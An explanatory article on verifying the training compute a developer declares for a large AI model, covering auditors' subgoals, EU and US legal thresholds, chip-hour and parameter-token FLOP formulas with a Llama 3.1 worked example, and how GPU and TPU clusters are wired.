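# What physical compute an auditor must inspect to verify a large AI training run

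## What an auditor of a training run has to establish

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Legislators in the European Union and several US states have set thresholds of training compute above which a developer has additional duties. Researchers who design verification for international treaties use the same measure. Usually only the developer knows the number, so such a law or treaty needs a way for an outsider to check it.

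Suppose a developer declares that it used 10^26 operations to train its newest model, all on one named cluster of 20,000 chips between March and May. An auditor can learn little about this claim from the finished model, because its file contains the trained weights but no reliable record of how much arithmetic produced them. The developer can also provide job logs and a signed statement, but its own staff produced both. For stronger evidence, the auditor would have to establish that the chips exist and are of the declared type, that they ran at roughly the declared pace through those months, that they were training this model, and that no chips elsewhere did part of the work.

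### What the chips do during training

A model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. It starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the model to get its predictions. A language model usually predicts the next piece of text at every position. Software compares the predictions with the real text and reduces the difference to one number, the error. In the backward pass, the chips work through the same arithmetic in reverse order to calculate how slightly increasing each weight would have changed the error. The weight update then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The chips repeat these stages on fresh examples many thousands of times.

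Developers usually then train the model on smaller, selected datasets (fine-tuning) or on scored attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). These later stages also change the weights, and in reinforcement learning the chips must generate the attempts as well.

Nearly all of the work in a training run is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about two billion FLOP, because each of the million entries in the result needs 1,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions. An accelerator, or AI chip, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU, has many small arithmetic units that do these operations in parallel. In the example, 10^26 FLOP over 20,000 chips and 92 days is about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.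 A single chip at that rate would take about 5,000 years to complete the run.

Auditors count compute because of its physical bulk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), compares compute with other things a verifier might track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space. Thousands of high-end chips running for months are hard to mistake for something else and comparatively hard to hide.

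### Four claims inside one declaration

Baker and colleagues call the party that checks the verifier, which may be a regulator, a hired auditor or another state. They call the party that runs the chips and has to show what they did the prover, though "operator" is plainer. They adapted their scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Operators first declare in confidence which large clusters they own and what they used them for. The verifier then has to establish that the declarations are true and complete. This task has four subgoals, and the developer's one sentence about 10^26 FLOP contains a claim for each.

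| Claim | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run used the stated compute | 1.A: declared uses are accurate | The model really took 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The run had the stated properties | 1.B: declared uses have the required properties | The training data contained biological sequences that the rules forbid |
| The known cluster ran nothing else of size | 2.A: declared clusters have no large undeclared uses | A second model trained on the same chips in weeks that the operator reported as idle |
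| No unknown cluster exists | 2.B: there are no large undeclared clusters | Part of the run took place in a building the verifier had never heard of |

Under Subgoal 1.A, an auditor checks whether the declared training produced the declared model, not only how much compute it used. The subgoal also covers inference (running finished models for users) and work unrelated to AI, because a false declaration of either could hide training.

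A developer might understate a run to stay below a legal limit. If the verifier knows the cluster's total capacity, however, this leaves chip time unexplained, and the developer has to invent another use for it. A developer might also overstate a run to hide another one. For example, declaring a run at twice its true size could account for chip time spent training a second, secret model. A verifier who only adds up the cluster's chip time would miss this because the total would be correct, so the verifier also has to check how much compute the declared run actually used.

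What an auditor has to establish also depends on whether the statement sets a minimum or a maximum. To show that a model took *at least* 10^26 FLOP, the first claim is enough. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip or simplify some subgoals when the question is only how an operator did use its chips. Showing that the model took *no more than* 10^26 FLOP is harder, because extra computation could have happened in the unreported hours of the known cluster or somewhere else, so the auditor must also establish the third and fourth claims. A developer that says it falls below a threshold is making this second kind of statement.

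An operator that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim the verifier checks worst. Baker and colleagues therefore put the overall chance of detection at roughly that of the weakest subgoal, but they add that small violations can add up. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, an operator could hide 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP on its known cluster and another 0.6 × 10^26 on a secret one, and neither amount alone would exceed the limit. They propose a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

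### What physical inspection can settle

Inspecting the hardware (the chips, their wiring, the traffic between them and the power they draw) helps most with the third claim. How many accelerators a cluster has, how hard they worked and for how long are physical facts that a verifier can use to calculate how much computing the declared jobs must account for.

Physical inspection can only partly verify the first claim. The number of chips, their speed and their running time set an upper limit on the compute used. But 20,000 busy chips look much the same whichever large model they are training. To link the compute to this particular model, the auditor also needs evidence from inside the run, such as copies of the weights saved during training, or segments of training that the auditor can repeat and compare.

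The second claim mostly can't be verified by inspecting hardware. An inspector has to test the data and the model to learn what data went into training and what the model can do. Secure hardware might at most provide a place to run those tests without exposing the developer's secrets.

The fourth claim covers hidden clusters both inside known data centres and in buildings of their own. Inspectors can search a known data centre, but no amount of access to known sites rules out a cluster at an unknown one. Inspection can help find unknown sites only indirectly. Baker and colleagues give the example of a register that lists where every high-end chip should be, which lets an inspector confirm that the chips are there and that nobody has moved them to a secret site. To find other hidden clusters, they look to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

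Their framework is reasoned from the literature and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed when RAND released it. The logic of the four subgoals does not depend on any experiment, but experiments are needed to show whether instruments can deliver what each subgoal needs. The researchers expect that operators could get around the technical methods until much more research and development is done.

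### Three kinds of operator

How much of this evidence a verifier needs depends on who the operator is.

The main risk with a cooperative company under domestic law is that it will make honest mistakes or round figures in its own favor. The company keeps records for its own engineers and accountants, it can be fined for a false statement, and its employees can report one. The verifier can therefore start with the company's logs and spot-check them against the hardware, for example by counting some of the chips or comparing a month's electricity use with the declared workload.

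When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has a second set of records. It bills for the use of its machines, so it has no obvious reason to understate that use. It can confirm how many chips the customer had and for how long, though often not what the customer computed on them. It also sees only its own machines, so if a customer splits a run between two providers, each sees only part of it. Baker and colleagues would require declarations from both owners and users of large clusters. They also think a duty to report would help assign blame, because a provider that reports a customer's violation identifies the customer as responsible, while a provider that should have noticed the violation and didn't report it may be complicit.

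A rival state is the hardest developer to audit. It can direct its companies, put pressure on witnesses and assign skilled engineers to the deception, and a foreign regulator can't force it to be honest by threatening fines. Its logs are weak evidence on their own, its chips may report false readings, and even the verifier's own instruments need protection against tampering. The state also has reason to fear that inspectors will steal its models. Baker and colleagues write for this case, and count a method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal what they do. The verifier might be a third party, as in nuclear safeguards, or the other government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

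Existing law deals with companies, and a method that would fail against a rival state may still work well for a domestic regulator. Not every audit should therefore be held to the standard needed to verify a treaty.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has the lower threshold. *Article 51* (European Commission site, text current to 27 July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The cluster in the example would reach that threshold in about nine days. The Commission can change the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that it had not committed to an update by April, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

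Providers estimate their own training compute. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, they may work from the hardware or from the model's design, but they must record their method and their estimate must be within 30% of the true figure. A provider could therefore in good faith estimate 0.9 × 10^25 for a run that took 1.2 × 10^25, and so place it below the threshold. A provider that passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and Freshfields notes that this duty may arise before training ends if the provider can foresee passing it. Early notice would help an inspector, who can measure a run in progress far more directly than a finished one.

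In the United States the figure is ten times higher. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. California's law uses the same threshold, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, except on audits. The Illinois count explicitly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier model. If the developer in the example spends another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning in a second data centre, the legal total rises to 1.2 × 10^26, and an auditor who visits only the named cluster cannot confirm it.

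None of these laws expressly lets an auditor into a training cluster. Illinois's law comes closest to providing for an ordinary audit. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", if need be on the developer's premises and without taking notes, but only checks whether the developer met the act's duties on safety frameworks and reporting. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Show Your Work*, calls the requirement relatively modest, since the audit does not evaluate the model's capability or whether the safeguards are adequate. The published transparency report need not include a compute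 figure either. The audit duty applies only to developers above the threshold, so a developer that wrongly counts itself below it would not hire an auditor who might notice the error.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes their job as assessing whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, and adds that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. An auditor could in principle ask about compute under these terms, but the job description does not include a right to inspect chips.

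The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). *Article 92*, on the European Commission's site, lets the Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lists model weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model" among the kinds of access it may demand. This infrastructure is hardware, but hosting ordinarily means running a finished model for its users, and the regulation does not mention the training cluster. The list is open-ended, so the Commission might argue that a disputed compute figure justifies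 inspecting the training cluster as well. Even if it won, the chips could by then have spent months on other work.

So far the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has relied on written requests for information. It sent the first formal requests in late August, covering safety and security, copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, the Office can carry out its own evaluation. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In an open letter in November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about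 themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, giving compute use as one of two examples, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

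## Calculating training compute from chip-hours

Developers calculate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting them as they happen. They work from either how long the chips ran or the size of the model and its training data. The first method suits physical inspection, because an auditor can count the chips and check how long they ran. The second depends on design details that many developers keep secret.

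### From chips and hours to FLOP

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

*training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation*

The peak is the highest arithmetic rate the manufacturer lists for the chip, and utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a public database of AI models, uses ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as an example. Its developer reported about 2,500 days of use on V100s, an older NVIDIA chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer had not published the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch AI had to assume both. An auditor with access to the operator's records can make a better estimate, but any of these records can be misleading.

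The operator's asset list gives the number and type of chips in the building, but the training run may not have used all of them. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it had a cluster of about 24,000 H100s (NVIDIA's main training chip at the time) but used at most about 16,000 of them for the run, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Multiplying all 24,000 chips by the length of the run would have overstated the compute by about 50%. Records from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, are a better source for the number of chips used. That number can also change during a run, so the auditor has to calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

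The scheduler also supplies the hours, as do the cloud provider's bills if the chips are rented. Both include time that didn't contribute to training the model. A customer may reserve a cluster days before training starts, or hold spare servers in case others break. Training also stops often. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After a failure, the job has to reload the last saved weights and repeat the work done since. Even so, Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

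The logs become unwieldy on larger clusters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips has about one failure every 30 minutes. It suggests that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. The operator would still have to keep the detailed logs, because an auditor would need them to spot-check the averages.

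The chip's data sheet lists several peak speeds for different number formats. Chips store decimal numbers in a fixed number of bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed but makes the numbers less precise. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. If an auditor assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the run used 8-bit, the result will be half the true figure at the same utilisation. The auditor can't detect this error from the asset list, because the same chip can use both formats.

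Sparsity can add another factor of two. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when half the weights in each small group are zero, and a data sheet may list a peak that includes the skipped operations. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, that peak is about 1,980 TFLOP/s, nearly the same as the 8-bit peak without sparsity. To use a peak figure, the auditor therefore needs to know which number format it refers to and whether it assumes sparsity.

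Specialists' figures also differ. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use an 8-bit peak of 1,513 TFLOP/s for the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. They also state that the two chips have the same peak, but NVIDIA's figure for the H100 would then put the H800's peak at 1,979 TFLOP/s, about 30% higher. If a run mixes number formats on the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format throughout, and accept that this may overstate the total.

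### From weights and tokens to FLOP

No record supplies the fourth factor, utilisation, directly. To calculate it, one has to know how much arithmetic the model needed, and this is also the basis of the second method:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total, so each weight takes two FLOP per token. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the error depends on the weight and on the incoming value. It needs the second result to continue back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four FLOP per weight for each token, and the two passes together take six. When a developer freezes some weights during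 fine-tuning, the chip doesn't have to calculate how the error depends on them, so Erben and colleagues count four FLOP per frozen weight instead of six.

The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example in which the developer ran 61 billion tokens through the model 164 times, so the number to use is 10 trillion.

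The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many blocks of weights for each token. Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb*'s (2026) compute estimates, has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for each token. For 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold. Using all 400 billion weights would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. An auditor who knew only the size of the model file could easily make this mistake, but could catch it with even rough chip-hour records. At 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the smaller figure corresponds to about one million H100-hours and the larger one to about 33 million.

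The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute per token as passages get longer, and Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula for training that consists mainly of passages above 100,000 tokens. The Commission's guidelines include a condition meant to exclude such cases. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Any model with a billion parameters meets this condition even with million-token passages, so a provider can't use it to tell when attention takes a lot of compute.

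### Model FLOP utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the rate at which chips do the arithmetic the model requires, divided by their combined peak rate. Meta stated that LLaMA 65B processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100 during training. At 6 × 65 billion FLOP per token, each chip did about 148 TFLOP/s of useful work. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 TFLOP/s, so the MFU was about 47%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.46% from the same figure, presumably because it also counts attention.

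Erben and colleagues give a usual utilization range of 20–60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% for large distributed runs. The remaining capacity goes unused mostly because the chips wait for data from memory, for other chips or for an earlier step to finish.

An auditor can first test the declaration in the opening example against these ranges. It would require each chip to do 629 TFLOP/s of useful work without a break. On an H100 this is 64% of the 16-bit peak, above both ranges. If the asset list shows H100s, the developer probably used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the MFU would be a normal 32%, or the declaration is wrong. Chips with a higher peak would reach this rate at a normal MFU, which is one reason to check the chip type.

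Developers also use hardware FLOP utilisation, which counts repeated calculations. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but chips often lack the memory to keep them all, so training software can discard some and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they do 8 FLOP per weight and token instead of 6, so a run with an MFU of 40% has a hardware utilisation of about 53%. This probably explains why the training-time formula for Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, has an 8 where the usual formula has a 6. The Commission doesn't require providers to count repeated calculations, so a provider that enters hardware utilisation in the formula may overstate its training compute by up to a third.

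The "GPU utilisation" percentage on an operator's dashboard is a much cruder measure than MFU. For NVIDIA chips, it is normally the share of time in which the chip was running any program. It can read 100% while the chip does a small fraction of the arithmetic it could, or even while the program waits for data from another chip. The Commission's guidelines define the fourth factor only as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation", which makes it easy to confuse the two measures. Their worked examples use 50%, which is reasonable for MFU but would be low for a dashboard reading during training.

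### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta documented the training of Llama 3.1 405B unusually well, though the model dates from 2024 and developers have trained larger ones since. It has 405 billion weights, all active for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, the total is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports.

The hardware method takes its chip-hours from Meta's model card, the fact sheet published with a model. The version on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, enough to occupy 16,384 chips for 78 days. Meta reports a 16-bit MFU of 38–43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the passages. At a peak of 989 TFLOP/s per chip and an MFU of 40%, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the architecture formula gives.

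| Calculation | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed architecture count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| 30.84 million H100-hours at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| The same, if 90% of the hours were useful training | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 30.84 million H100-hours at 40% of the 8-bit peak | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 30.84 million H100-hours at 100% of the 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 |

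Attention explains part of the gap. Most of the training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but roughly 5% of the tokens came in a final stage with passages of up to 131,000. Erben and colleagues' count of 4.06 × 10^25 includes the attention compute for both. The rest of the gap probably comes from interruptions. Meta gives its MFU for particular training set-ups, apparently as measured while training was running, but the model card gives the total chip time. Meta reports that "higher than 90%" of training time was useful, so the best hardware estimate is between 4.0 × 10^25 (if 90% of the chip-hours were useful) and 4.4 × 10^25 (if all were). Erben and colleagues' count is within that range. The chip-hours may also include later fine-tuning, but Erben and colleagues roughly estimate the main supervised stage at only 1% of the original training.

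The last two rows of the table show the results if an auditor uses the wrong peak or mistakes a dashboard percentage for MFU. The second error would put the model above the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, although its training used less than half that much compute.

The full-peak calculation still gives a useful upper limit on compute, because a chip can't exceed its peak. An auditor who knows the chip-hours can calculate this limit without relying on the developer's claims about utilisation. A run of fewer than 28 million H100-hours must have used less than 10^26 FLOP if all its arithmetic was 16-bit. If the chips could have used 8-bit arithmetic, the cutoff is 14 million hours. This test won't clear a run that exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but it clears only fairly small runs. At 40% MFU, a 16-bit run would need about 70 million hours to reach 10^26 FLOP, so many runs well below that threshold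 would fail the test and need a closer look.

### When the two methods are one calculation

The two Llama results look like separate confirmations, but both depend on an estimate of how much arithmetic the model needed. If a developer calculates its average MFU over a whole run from the architecture formula, it calculates:

*utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × seconds × peak)*

If utilization is calculated from the declared parameters and tokens, putting it into the hardware formula cancels the number of chips, the running time in seconds and the peak speed per chip, which leaves 6 × parameters × tokens. The two methods will then agree exactly, even if the declared number of tokens is false.

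Suppose Meta had reported its chip-hours honestly but declared only 7.8 trillion tokens, half the real number. The architecture formula would give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The MFU calculated from those tokens would be about 17%, and the hardware formula would use that MFU and give the same total. The only warning would be the low MFU, which a developer could blame on network trouble or an inefficient model. If the true MFU had been 50%, the calculated one would be 25%, which is within the normal range of 20–60%. Checking only that the MFU is plausible can therefore miss an understatement by as much as a factor of three.

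The comparison for Llama is only partly circular. Meta published the MFU of its training set-ups in one document and the total chip-hours in another, so the comparison tests whether processing the declared tokens at the declared speed would take roughly the declared hours. A false token count would have produced a mismatch unless Meta had also changed the speed or the hours. But all of these numbers came from Meta, and a developer that intended to deceive could make them consistent.

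The hardware method is an independent check only if the auditor gets the utilisation from a source other than the developer's token count. The operator could, for example, train the declared model on the declared chips for a few minutes while the auditor times it. Multiplying the measured speed by the recorded hours then gives the number of tokens the run could have processed. This works only if the test uses the same model and settings as the real run. The cluster's energy consumption provides another independent check, because it limits how much arithmetic the chips can have done.

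### What the EU counts

Before calculating training compute, an auditor has to know which computation to count. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, providers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, including the original training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

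The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the provider discarded, so if it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, the compute for all 100 belongs in the total. Generation can take more compute than the training itself. During Llama's fine-tuning, Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best one. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at two FLOP per weight, while training on it takes six. For answers of equal length, generating the candidates therefore took roughly 3 to 10 times as much compute as training once on the chosen answer. Applying the architecture formula to the training tokens alone would miss all the compute used for generation.

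The guidelines' annex on compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name. Its weight updates clearly count. The attempts that a model generates for scoring are much like private synthetic data, so the same rule should cover them, including the failed ones, but the Commission doesn't say this outright. Generating these attempts can take a lot of compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it.

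Reinforcement learning also makes chip-hours harder to convert to FLOP. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for it than for ordinary training, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently. They give a range of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Across both ranges, one million H100-hours of 16-bit reinforcement learning could be about 4 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP. An auditor would need measurements from the run itself to narrow this down.

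Providers do not have to count compute used for model evaluations, safety testing or experiments that only informed their staff. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning, and of a parent model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. Erben and colleagues recommend some different rules, such as leaving out the generation of synthetic data that could be used to train other models. They acknowledge, however, that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

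All operations count equally, whatever their precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic will therefore reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips at the same utilisation. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that models trained in different formats with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability.

Providers judge for themselves whether an estimate falls within the permitted 30%. Under the guidelines, this margin is a percentage of the reported estimate rather than the true figure, so a provider may report 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a true value of up to 1.17 × 10^25. Llama's two results, 3.8 and 4.4 × 10^25, differ by less than this margin. But a run a quarter as large would come to 0.95 × 10^25 by the architecture formula and 1.1 × 10^25 by the hardware formula, so its provider could stay below the EU threshold by choosing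 the architecture formula.

### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues propose closing this gap by making providers report both estimates. The regulator would then average the two, using the geometric mean (the square root of their product) according to the study's main text, but the harmonic mean according to its annex. Across the study's 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This is more than the Commission's 30% margin, so estimates from honest providers using different methods could often fall on different sides of a threshold.

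The study would treat a more than tenfold difference between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Estimates for the same model usually agree to within a factor of two, so this test would catch only gross errors. The study acknowledges that comparing a provider's own figures cannot detect fraud, and says that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

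They also discuss checking against cloud providers' records, and suggest that measuring traffic between chips could lower the upper limit calculated from chip-hours. A regulator could also compare a model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute it knows, and investigate any model that does unusually well for its declared compute. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute this way, but warns that performance predicts compute less well when models differ in design, data or training, so a strong result could come from better methods rather than hidden compute.

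Epoch AI counts operations from the model's design whenever it can, because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Erben and colleagues instead recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it covers any training technique and reveals less about how the developer built its model. The choice depends mainly on what information is available. Epoch AI works from published papers, while an auditor on site can obtain the logs and measure the speed, which removes most of Epoch AI's objection to the hardware method.

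However, the hardware formula can't show which model the chip-hours were used for, and a developer may use most of its chip-hours on work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

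These are uncertain estimates for three companies, and they measure money rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic was probably higher than their share of the spending. Even so, a developer has a lot of other computing in which to hide part of a run. If OpenAI had mislabelled only a tenth of its other spending, and that money had really gone into its final runs, those runs would have cost about twice as much as estimated. An auditor could not rule this out from the job names in the scheduler's log, because the operator's own staff choose them.

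## How a training cluster is built and wired

A chip can join a training run only if it can exchange data quickly enough with the other chips. The wiring therefore limits which chips could have trained a model together, regardless of how the operator labeled the job.

### From chip to pod

NVIDIA (2025) has published a reference architecture for GB200 clusters, which is a standard plan that customers can build from. Each server is a flat tray with four accelerators, two host processors and several network cards. A rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 accelerators, along with nine trays of switches, which receive data on one port and forward it through another. The switches connect the accelerators over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link. The switch trays contain 18 switch chips in total, and every accelerator has one NVLink connection to each chip, so any accelerator in the rack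 can reach any other through a single switch chip.

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by the fastest links. In the GB200 design, this is the rack, where each accelerator can move 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) over NVLink, counting both directions. A slower scale-out network connects the racks, and each accelerator reaches it through a network card that carries 400 gigabits per second each way. At eight bits to a byte, that is 0.1 TB/s counting both directions, an eighteenth of the NVLink speed. Eight racks make a "scalable unit" of 576 accelerators, which needs 1.2 megawatts, and the design gives switch counts for up to 16 units, or 9,216 accelerators.

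NVIDIA says its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. It also has 72 accelerators, but its NVLink speed has doubled to 3.6 TB/s per accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a total of 260 TB/s for the rack. The scale-out speed has grown more, to 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) per accelerator. If that figure is for one direction, as is usual for network cards, NVLink is now nine times as fast as the scale-out network, down from 18 times.

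Google builds its clusters differently, with the fastest links extending beyond the rack. These links join up to 9,216 Ironwood chips, also sold as TPU7x, into one pod, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Each rack holds 16 boards with four chips each, Wccftech reports.

| | NVIDIA GB200 plan | Google Ironwood pod |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per tray or board | 4 | 4 |
| Chips per rack | 72 | 64 |
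| Scale-up domain | One rack, 72 chips | Up to 144 racks, 9,216 chips |
| Speed per chip within the domain, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Speed per chip to other racks, both directions | 0.1 TB/s | Part of the 1.2 TB/s |
| Racks for 9,216 chips | 128 | 144 |

A "pod" has no fixed size. It has up to 9,216 chips at Google, 3,072 in the cluster where Meta trained Llama 3, and up to 1,152 in NVIDIA's plan for cloud providers. In the Vera Rubin generation, it is 40 racks of mixed equipment. A declaration should therefore give the number of chips.

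### Switched networks and torus wiring

NVIDIA's scale-out network has layers of switches. Accelerators connect to leaf switches, leaf switches to spine switches, and, in clusters of more than one unit, spine switches to core switches. Data for a distant rack travels up through the layers and back down. The plan for 9,216 accelerators has 512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core switches. Each rack has four leaf switches, one for each accelerator position in a tray, so each leaf switch serves 18 accelerators. The network is non-blocking, which means the upper layers have enough capacity for every accelerator to send at full speed at the same time.

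Many operators save money by giving the upper layers less capacity than the chips below could fill, and the ratio between the two is called the oversubscription. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, each rack held 16 H100s in two servers, 192 racks formed a pod, and eight pods formed the cluster of about 24,000 chips. Each chip had a 400 Gb/s connection. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the network was non-blocking within a pod but had an oversubscription of 7 to 1 between pods. If all 3,072 chips in a pod sent data to other pods at once, each would get only about 57 Gb/s. Meta designed its software to keep most traffic within pods, so an oversubscribed link between two groups of chips doesn't prove that they worked on different models.

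Each Ironwood chip connects to its neighbours without switches, through six direct links, two for each dimension of a three-dimensional grid. The basic block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which fills one rack. A chip on the surface of a simple cube would have fewer than six neighbours, so extra links connect each face to the opposite one, forming a torus. Data for a distant chip pass through the chips in between, and in a single cube wired this way no chip is more than six links from any other.

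Google builds larger shapes by connecting the cubes to each other instead of looping each cube's links back to itself. Each of a cube's six faces has 16 chips, so 96 links lead out of it. These links go to optical circuit switches, which join one fibre to another and hold that light path open without reading the data. On the earlier TPUv4, according to Google's slides about Ironwood (2025), the operator could combine any free blocks in the pool into a "slice" for one job, and leave out a broken block without losing much of the pod.

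An auditor can trace the cables in such a pod to learn which racks the operator could have connected. The optical switch settings determined whether those racks formed one large machine or ten small ones in a given week, so the auditor also needs a history of those settings.

### How the chips divide the work

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, and one chip would be far too slow to train it. Operators therefore divide the model and the training data among many chips. They can do this in four main ways, and each puts a different load on the wiring.

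Data parallelism uses several copies of the model and gives each copy different examples. In the backward pass, each copy calculates gradients, the numbers that show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The copies have to combine their gradients before updating their weights, or they would become different models. They do this once per training step, which covers one batch of examples and one update, and they can start sending gradients while the backward pass is still running. Data parallelism moves a lot of data but tolerates delay, so operators run it over the longest links in the cluster.

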